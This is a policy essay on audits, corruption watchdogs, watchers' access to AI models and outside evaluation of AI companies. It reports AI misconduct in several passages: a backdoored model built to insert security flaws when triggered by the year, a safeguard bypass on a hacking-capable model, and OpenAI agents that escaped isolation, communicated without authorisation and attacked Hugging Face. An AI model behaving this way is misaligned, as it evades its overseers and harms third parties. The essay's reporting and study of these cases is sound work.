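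### Road building in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) describes an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with public money. In some randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that government auditors would check their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. Other villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explain how they spent the money, in some cases with an anonymous comment form.

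To measure theft, engineers dug into the finished roads and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel they contained. They also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared what each road should have cost with what the village said it had spent. In villages that weren't promised an audit, 27.7 per cent of the money was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that were. The size of the drop is uncertain, and Olken's estimates range from 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the method. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit, because theft fell just as much where the auditors came only after the road was finished.

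The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent but hardly changed the total amount missing. They reduced the theft of wages, but not of materials, which made up three-quarters of the spending. Olken attributes this to the free-rider problem that Mancur Olson described. A labourer who hasn't received his wages has a strong reason to speak up, while the whole village shares the loss from a thin layer of gravel. The comment forms reduced theft only where schools, rather than neighbourhood heads, handed them out. The heads seem to have given them mainly to people who already liked the project.

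Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money disappeared. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or tender papers, and hardly any could have supported a prosecution. Officials still had some reason to worry, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Olken estimates that audits cut the missing share to about 6 per cent where the village head faced re-election within two years. This suggests that audits reduce losses more when voters can soon remove the official, although election dates were not part of the experiment, so other differences between villages may explain some of the effect.

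An audit cost $335 per village and prevented about $468 of theft. AI could lower the cost by reading the receipts, though someone would still have to inspect the road. Officials also adapted to the audits by giving more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

### Audits by lottery in Brazil

In 2003 Brazil's comptroller general, the CGU, began picking municipalities by public lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the results. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan studied 373 of these municipalities whose mayors could run again in 2004. Some were audited before the election and others after it, at random.

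On average, an audit before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of re-election. The effect depended on the report's contents. Publishing a report of two corrupt acts before the vote cut the mayor's chance by 7 percentage points, and a report of three cut it by almost 14. In towns with a local radio station, a report of two corrupt acts cut it by 11 points, and a clean report raised it by 17. Rivals helped to spread the findings. In Viçosa, Alagoas, the challenger displayed them on a large screen in the town centre and won by 200 votes.

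The lottery sometimes picked the same municipality more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, could study how an audit affects later behaviour. Auditors found 8 per cent fewer corrupt acts in municipalities that had been audited before than in those audited for the first time. An audit also raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, or roughly 30 extra legal actions on a base of 140. Most of these extra actions were in municipalities with their own judicial district.

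Using a statistical model of mayors' choices, Avis and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences and much less to voters, but the data are too limited to be sure of that split. Earlier audits did not measurably reduce mismanagement, which the auditors also recorded but which did not lead to legal action. This also suggests that legal consequences mattered more than voters, but the estimate is imprecise, and mismanagement could have fallen as much as corruption did.

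### Voters who did not react

*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports on coordinated trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. In the two months before an election, researchers used leaflets, text messages or videos to give individual voters accurate information about their politicians, such as their irregular spending or their work in parliament. The research teams agreed on their methods in advance and promised to publish whatever they found. They completed six of the seven trials they had planned.

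Across 24,007 observations, information raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points when it was better than voters had expected and by 0.4 points when it was worse, but neither effect differs significantly from zero. The trials could have missed an effect of a point or two, but their margin of error rules out an average loss as large as the 7 points that Ferraz and Finan found for mayors with two corrupt acts. The information did not even change what voters thought of the politicians' honesty and effort.

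One of the six trials took place in Brazil and also dealt with mayors' finances, so the country alone can't explain the difference. The way voters got the news may explain more. Someone who gets a leaflet doesn't know whether the neighbours got one. A radio report reaches the whole town, and a rival can repeat it every day until the vote. In three of the trials, researchers also gave out the information in public. When they did, good news had a large effect, though mostly because of a single trial, and bad news still had none. Publicity is therefore a plausible explanation, but it lacks good experimental support.

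In the successful cases, somebody also had the power to act and a personal reason to use it. A challenger gains office by defeating a corrupt mayor, and a prosecutor can advance their career by winning a conviction, but a single voter gains almost nothing from studying a leaflet about municipal accounts.

### Rosie and the unanswered requests

Automated watchdogs have faced the same difficulty. In 2016 three Brazilian friends started Operação Serenata de Amor, a volunteer project. They used money from 1,286 donors to build Rosie, a program that checks expense claims by members of Congress. Odilla and Veloso (2024) studied the project in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, using interviews, its chat groups and its documents.

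Rosie soon flagged thousands of claims. In January 2017 volunteers spent five days checking them by hand and sent the lower house 587 requests about 971 reimbursements. The small office responsible could not cope and sent standard replies telling the volunteers to ask the politicians directly. The volunteers received only 62 answers.

The project team then went to the audit court and the prosecutors, and learned that the authorities open a case only when the loss exceeds 10,000 or 76,000 reais, depending on the procedure. One congressman had claimed 727 reais for 13 meals in a day, which he repaid in 2016 after the project caught him. Thirteen such claims would total 9,451 reais, still below the lower limit. The limits are reasonable, since an investigation can cost more than a small claim is worth, but they meant that officials were least likely to pursue the kind of offences Rosie was best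 at finding.

One of the founders therefore created a Twitter account on which Rosie named the politicians. The founders say some politicians responded by paying money back. Odilla and Veloso call this public naming the project's "Plan B", because the volunteers turned to it only after the official route failed. A similar group, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), relies more on human volunteers. It estimates that politicians have repaid over 6.22 million reais because of its work, and one of them went to prison.

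### Catching a bad contract before anyone signs it

Government auditors, unlike volunteers, can make an agency respond. The CGU built a tool called Alice in 2015 and shared it with Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, the TCU, which audits public spending. Alice scans new tenders every day and emails auditors about suspicious ones, often before the agency has signed a contract. At that stage officials can still correct the terms or cancel the purchase, and nobody has to prove a crime or recover money already spent.

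In 2024 the tool analysed 118,069 purchases, according to the regional news site Jornal Panorama Minas. The CGU opened 206 audits covering 25.57 billion reais, and the audits it completed saved 257 million. Bodies that the CGU oversees made only 19,904 of the purchases, but even if all 206 audits were of those purchases, the CGU audited about one in a hundred of them. Menezes (2022) estimates that the TCU's use of Alice between 2017 and 2020 prevented 291 million reais of possibly improper spending.

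These savings are hard to interpret. After one alert, officials cut the estimated price of some engineering work by about 100 million reais, but competition between bidders might have brought the price down anyway. The figures also lack a comparison group like the one the lottery provided. In a chapter on Brazil's anti-corruption technologies, Odilla names choosing a measure of success as one of the main difficulties.

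Many alerts had no consequences. *Bots against corruption*, which examines 31 such tools in Brazil, quotes a developer who said that auditors complained of overflowing inboxes and that the TCU had too few staff to check every alert. The interviews date from 2020 and 2021, and better models should raise fewer false alarms, but they have not eliminated them. *Matriz de Evidências*, part of a 2025 review of Alice's alerts, rejects one about a tender that required companies to be registered, because the winner had to show its registration only after getting the contract and the rule had not excluded any bidder.

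A narrower search may suit a small staff better, because a team can't properly follow up 118,069 tenders. It can follow up 95, the number the TCU analysed between April 2022 and February 2023, when it used Alice to help monitor federal purchases of information technology. Those tenders were worth more than 6 billion reais, and the TCU sent 42 electronic messages while analysing them, nearly one for every two tenders.

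Transparency International Ukraine launched Dozorro in 2016 to monitor Prozorro, the website through which Ukraine's public bodies buy goods and services. Anyone can comment on a tender, and civil-society groups check suspicious ones and take them up with the buyer, state auditors or the police. Dozorro later added software trained on experts' judgements of earlier tenders. The groups can't cancel a contract, so if the buyer ignores them, the outcome depends on whether the auditors or the police act.

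### If punishment is the scarce part

Suppose 10,000 officials pad their expenses and prosecutors can bring 50 cases a year. Let E be the number of officials against whom watchdogs have good evidence, and K the number of cases prosecutors can bring. The number of prosecutions is then the smaller of the two:

min(E, K).

Raising E from 10 to 50 leads to 40 more prosecutions, but raising it further to 10,000 adds none, and the average official still faces a 0.5 per cent chance of prosecution. AI that reads every receipt would add little here, and the extra complaints could slow down an already overloaded court.

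Avis and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their simulations, raising the legal penalty for corruption by 10 per cent reduces corruption by 9.8 per cent. Raising the chance of an audit by 10 per cent reduces it by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term ones. More detection therefore reduces corruption at least about as much as harsher punishment. But the simulations change one factor at a time, so they hold the chance of punishment after each audit fixed as audits increase. That is realistic for a 10 per cent increase. If AI multiplied the number of exposed officials by a hundred and the courts stayed the same size, most of those officials would go unpunished.

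More evidence can still help prosecutors choose cases. If they can compare all 10,000 officials, they can pursue the 50 largest thefts instead of the first 50 discovered. If they announce this policy in advance, every official has a reason to steal less than the worst offenders. This works better against large thefts than against small ones, such as inflated lunch expenses.

### Can proof create its own punishment?

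Defenders of low-cost scrutiny can reply that it can increase punishment by giving other people good evidence to act on. The Brazilian audits support this, since the reports led to extra prosecutions and gave challengers something to campaign on. But the courts and contested elections already existed, and the audits increased prosecutions much less in places without a judicial district.

Many small cases together can also attract attention that one would not. In 2013 an official at the TCU warned the founder of OPS that a single complaint would probably go nowhere. So OPS filed complaints about 20 members of Congress together, and the official put the founder in touch with a journalist. A popular Sunday television programme then named the politicians. AI makes it much easier to gather cases like this or, where the rules allow it, to add up one politician's small claims until they exceed a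 legal threshold.

Lenders and donors can punish officials by withholding money, but this works only if the person who decides is independent of the person who stole. The World Bank financed the Indonesian roads, and the programme paid each village in three instalments, releasing the second and third only after a village meeting had approved the accounts. The threat was weak because usually only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, and most of them belonged to the village elite.

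Ukraine shows how much depends on that independence. In July 2025 parliament put the national anti-corruption bureau and its specialised prosecutors under the control of the prosecutor general, a political appointee. People protested in the streets, and the European Union, which was helping to finance the state, objected. Parliament reversed the decision nine days later. In November the bureau revealed an alleged kickback scheme worth about $100 million at the state nuclear company, and parliament dismissed two ministers. The investigators had about 1,000 hours of recordings, evidence that no program could have found by searching public tenders. The protests and the EU's objection mattered mainly because they protected an institution that could bring charges.

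Proof therefore leads to punishment most reliably where somebody already has the power to punish and lacks only a good case. Where a ruler controls the courts, the elections and the money, documenting another thousand thefts may change little until the ruler loses control of one of them. The records could matter then, if somebody has kept them safe.

### When people stop paying attention

People can also get bored with constant exposure. Rosie's Twitter account had almost 40,000 followers, but its posts drew few likes or comments, and politicians rarely replied. When it stopped posting in November 2022, few people noticed, and it was still inactive in October 2023. Boredom was only part of the problem, because Twitter had blocked Rosie for automatically tagging politicians, and Rosie's creators say engagement fell once it stopped tagging them. The project was also short of money and had new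 priorities.

Odilla and Veloso warn that exposing corruption without punishing it may make people more tolerant of it. Ferraz and Finan's study of the Brazilian elections suggests how this could happen. They found that voters already expected some corruption and punished only mayors who turned out to be more corrupt than expected. If a bot reports two thefts by every mayor, voters may come to expect two and stop voting mayors out over them.

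A watchdog can reduce this risk by publishing less often and timing its reports for, say, the weeks before a vote or the days before an agency signs a contract. It can also report when it finds no wrongdoing. In towns with a radio station, an audit that found no corruption helped a mayor more than an audit that found two corrupt acts hurt a mayor, but a bot that posts only suspicious receipts doesn't give honest politicians this benefit.

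## Which AI the watchers can get, and how soon

The volunteers behind Rosie wrote their own program and could run it for as long as they could pay for a server. Most watchers now depend on models that somebody else built, and often on somebody else's computers. The access gap between them and the centre may exist because the centre has a better model, more compute to run it on, permission to use a model that others can't get, or a head start in using the same model.

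### How far behind the open models are

A reporter with a subscription can use much the same public models as a ministry can. If she wants one that no company can take away, she needs an open-weight model, and those are somewhat worse.

Raschka (2026) measured the lag between open and closed models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by looking up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

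Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that open models have been four months behind on average since January. In cybersecurity, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident, so the longer figure is probably closer to what an auditor would experience with her own documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, similarly guessed that the version of Kimi released in the summer was about six months behind despite its excellent scores.

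All these figures compare open models with publicly available closed ones. A newspaper investigating an AI company may face a wider gap, because the company can also use its unreleased models.

### Who has the chips

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few can run it. Its files are about 1.56 terabytes, and a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists a setup with 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. A newsroom that has to keep a leaked document on its own machines therefore uses a much weaker model than the ones behind the headline figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer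 graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

More compute also makes the same model more capable. Lyptus Research measured how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models could complete half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Lyptus found that this ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was worth about ten months of progress. On such tasks, a watcher who can afford only a fifth of the centre's compute would do about as well as one with all of that compute and a model ten months older.

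Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, up from 40 per cent in 2019. They put about three-quarters of the power in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though their data covered only a small part of the world's AI chips. Watchers can rent chips by the hour, but often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which is awkward for anyone investigating those companies. Chips can also run short. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, temporarily stopped taking new subscribers after it announced K3.

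### Models that need permission

Being able to pay for a model doesn't guarantee access to it. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), in April Anthropic let only a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government test its strongest model, Mythos, because it considered a public release too dangerous.

The US government has since tried to make its own early access routine. An executive order signed on 2 June and printed in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get them, and the government helps to choose those partners. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* describes the aim as letting defenders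 secure their systems before attackers get the same tools.

That is a sensible aim, but it means the executive picks the partners, and the resulting list is suited to protecting infrastructure. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those who should get help with cybersecurity, but it doesn't mention courts, newspapers or independent auditors. The government had still not published the scheme in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear which models the scheme covers.

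The government can also take a model away. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. It reportedly gave Anthropic as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 do hacking tasks its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic answered that other public models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed.

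Two weeks later, the department let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Everyone else had to wait until 1 July for Fable 5, and the government restricted Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

An auditor who relied on Fable 5 could have switched to another company's model for those nineteen days, so the immediate harm to watchers was probably small. There is no sign that officials wanted to hamper them. But no published criteria limited what officials could do, and a government that did want to hamper its critics could use the same power. The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the executive to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. Under its proposal, an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing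 it.

### When being late matters

Suppose a closed model can match every payment a city makes against the register of companies, and an open-weight model can do the same three months later. An audit office that waits for the open model finishes three months later but loses nothing else, because the payments don't get harder to check. The same is true of many fixed tasks. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that the cost of a task drops enormously once an open model can do it, while the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. Three months can still be too long to wait if the city holds an election in that time.

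In a contest between two sides, such as a lawsuit or an attempt to hack a newspaper, the watchers stay behind for as long as progress continues. If ability doubles every D months and the watchers get each advance L months after the centre, the centre's lead is

2^(L / D).

If AI capability doubles every four months, a three-month lag leaves the centre with AI 1.7 times as capable as the watchers'. If an audit office takes two years to buy a model that the ministry already uses, and the ministry keeps upgrading, the ministry's AI will be 64 times as capable as the audit office's.

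| Source of the delay | Months behind | Centre's lead if ability doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government gets a model 30 days early | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Best open-weight model | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity | 6.5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Model that fits on a consumer graphics card | 12 | 8 | 3.3 |
| Slow purchasing | 24 | 64 | 11 |

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the doubling time. METR, the nonprofit whose method Lyptus borrowed, applies it to software tasks. Its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months, which would leave the centre 48 times ahead after a two-year lag instead of 64. Its earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was seven months. Progress may have sped up since January. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*,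 METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. If ability doubled every two months, the centre would be 2.8 times ahead with a three-month lag and 4,096 times ahead with a two-year lag. The second figure mainly shows why such a curve shouldn't be extended for two years.

The measurements are rough. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours, but Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) notes that the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's ability at messy real work is lower than such tests suggest and is growing more slowly. Much investigative work is messy. Being able to handle tasks 64 times as long also doesn't bring a proportional increase in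 results such as lawsuits won.

The centre can also be slow to buy AI. If a ministry takes 18 months to buy a model and its auditor takes 24, the six-month difference puts the ministry 2.8 times ahead rather than 64 times. Even so, slow purchasing can set watchers back far more than having to use open models. An audit office could be better off using this month's open-weight model than waiting two years for the best closed one.

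### Who is using it already

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025. The Government Accountability Office found that reported uses at eleven agencies had roughly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282 over the same period.

A count of uses is a poor measure of power, because a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits counts as much as a system that screens visa applications. The inventory also leaves out individual uses at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which matter most for surveillance and force.

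Congress has been slower to adopt at least one AI product. In March 2024, the House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot, and it didn't announce a trial for up to 6,000 of them until September 2025. In the meantime, staff could use a paid version of ChatGPT for some research.

Courts have better reasons for caution, since someone can lose their home or freedom because of a mistake in a judgment. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings and later said that their staff had used AI to draft them. But many judges and court staff were using AI before their institutions were ready for it. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of the judges, prosecutors and other court professionals who answered had used AI tools for work, and only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

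In 2024 the Thomson Reuters Foundation surveyed just over 200 journalists in developing countries. About 82 per cent used AI, but only 13 per cent said their newsroom had an official policy on it. Without a policy, a reporter may upload a source's documents to a company's servers.

Some watchers get AI early. Brazil's audit court, the TCU, gave its staff an assistant called ChatTCU in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The surveys and inventories suggest that individual watchers adopt AI quickly and that their institutions often hold them back. These sources count different things, so they can't show that the executive is ahead everywhere.

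Price explains only part of the delay. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its chatbot to US executive agencies for a dollar per agency for a year, and Anthropic soon made a similar offer to all three branches of government. Security checks, procurement rules and lack of training take longer to deal with, and the central government sometimes controls these too. A government that pays for its auditors' computers can keep the auditors two years behind without interfering in an audit. It would help if courts and auditors had their own technology budgets and could join the executive's contracts on the day it signs them.

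### Working with somebody else's model

A supplier can cut off a watcher openly, as Anthropic had to in June, or quietly make its model less useful. The security company Hacktron tests open-weight models partly for this reason. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that hidden restrictions sometimes stop closed models from working well on security tasks, so that an older version can do better than a new one. They mind outright refusals less, because they at least know about them.

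An audit office can guard against this by keeping a set of old cases whose answers it knows and testing each new version of the model on them. If the old model found 45 of 50 rigged contracts and the new one finds 30, something has gone wrong, whatever the reason.

This test would miss a hidden loyalty that affects only certain people. A model that overlooks evidence against one minister, for example, would pass if none of the old cases involved her. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a model can be trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular detail. Their model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. They built the model as a demonstration, so it is not evidence that any company sells one like it.

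Auditors could test for this by giving a model the same contract twice, once with the minister's brother as the owner of the winning company and once with a stranger, and comparing the answers. The security company CrowdStrike ran a similar test in 2025 on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model's code had serious flaws 19 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent when the prompt added that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training than deliberate. Either way, downloading a model protects watchers from losing access to it, but not from whatever its maker trained into it, which matters because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

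Watchers are also more likely to miss the same wrongdoing when they all use the same few models. Suppose five organisations check a ministry's accounts and each would miss one fraud in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss the same fraud only about once in 3,000 cases. If they all rely on one model and accept its answers, they will all miss the same one in five, and a ministry that learns which frauds the model misses can commit more of those.

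Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because the models often make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. People who check a random sample of the records themselves are more likely to notice what all the models miss.

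### Should everyone have capable AI?

Giving capable models to as many people as possible would greatly narrow the access gap. Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum has argued for spreading AI widely, together with technology that makes people harder to attack. In a 2023 essay he proposed speeding up work on technologies such as secure software, clean indoor air, vaccines and tools for spotting false information, which protect people without requiring them to trust a powerful protector. He called the idea "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

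Buterin applied the argument to advanced AI in 2025, in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone. He objected that in the scenario, the leading AI becomes enormously more capable while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He thought that if many people had good AI of their own, the leading AI would find it harder to hack or manipulate them. For a newspaper, this could mean running a model on its own computers to look for break-ins and fake sources.

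People can also use the same models to attack, and no one can recall the model files once people have downloaded them. GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or hazardous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Reporters and their sources use browsers too, so giving everyone such a model doesn't automatically help the weaker side.

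Barak, who works on AI safety, argued in July in *All Watched Over* against the view, held by some people, that only a government or a few careful companies should hold the most capable AI. He says governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its mass surveillance, but Barak argues that in hindsight the loss of liberty wasn't worth it in either case. He wants developers to invest in safeguards but to judge both the risks and the safeguards by evidence, because pursuing perfect safety would fail and also take away people's liberty. He also doubts that centralised power would lead to a decentralised future, since bloody revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

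Barak's examples are a good warning about governments that ask for emergency powers. They are less helpful for deciding who should have a model that could help make a pathogen, because a single user might do more harm than all the spies of the 1950s. Buterin, who also takes this kind of risk seriously, suggested in January 2025 that governments should be able, as a last resort, to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

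Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that nobody can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. If open models catch up in six or seven months, withholding a model delays those users by only that long. A short delay still makes sense for hacking, because companies can use those months to repair their software. It helps less with biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine can take longer than that. There is little reason to delay access to AI for reading budgets and court files.

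Most watchers need AI for that kind of reading, so developers could give them nearly everything they need while restricting hacking and biology capabilities. But the people who protect newsrooms, unions and opposition parties from spyware need models that are good at hacking, and they have the most to lose if the executive alone decides who counts as a trusted partner. Congress could reserve places for them and let a body outside the executive choose who gets those places.

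Watchers could also use publicly owned AI. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose files, training data and code are all open to inspection. Watchers can check what went into it, which they can't do with Kimi. But the larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

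Public ownership also creates a new centre of power if the government runs the model. Prewitt (2025) warns in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy* that states that control leading models will find it hard to stay accountable to their citizens. A university or an independent foundation would be a safer owner, though it would still need funding.

Prewitt sees more promise in data that the leading companies don't have. A hospital system, for instance, could use its patients' records to build a medical model that competes with much larger ones. An audit court could try the same by training an open-weight model on decades of confidential case files to recognise rigged tenders. The model would not have to match the leading models at anything else, and a ministry under audit could not buy a better one from a company that had never seen the files.

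## Watching the AI companies themselves

A leading AI company is harder to watch than a ministry because it builds the AI that its watchers use and keeps the records of how it trained and tested its models. Outsiders usually need the company's permission to check its safety claims.

In the summer of 2026, an accident at OpenAI gave them more reason to ask. The company's AI agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted several days and hundreds of agents eventually joined it, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

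### Who watches, and with what resources

METR investigated the attack with another nonprofit, Redwood Research. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees and later secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November, more than a thousand times as much. But METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the nonprofit was short of talent rather than money, although its job postings offered up to $503,000 a year.

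AI companies want the same people. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* lists economists and philosophers who recently left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor and also gets to see what the company is building.

Governments have their own testers. Britain gave what became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, but the institute can't compel a company to hand over a model. Courts can order companies to produce documents. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about its risks.

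Employees know more than any of these outsiders. In July, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company can fire a few people more easily than a thousand engineers. OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had improperly shared information in an outside collaboration on safety, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Even if OpenAI was right, its remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

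### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It included independent evaluation but did not specify how evaluators should work.

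On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share the architecture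 when enough is at stake, and that the six can't share what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it may say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

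Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of the company's risk reports and needs approval to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms, which differ a good deal.

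| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during one very large training run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
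| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the clearest right to publish bad news. It may place six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It can remove confidential evidence behind a finding, but Apollo may then explain how that affects its conclusions. The agreement is still much narrower than Altman's promise. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others.

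Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's staff Slack (quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation. An engineer who wants to report a manager is unlikely to contact Apollo on those terms. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

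Mowshowitz also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. A company's models could pass every test while the company ignores its own rules on when to release them.

The new terms improve on a pilot that OpenAI ran in July and August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

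### What METR found and could not print

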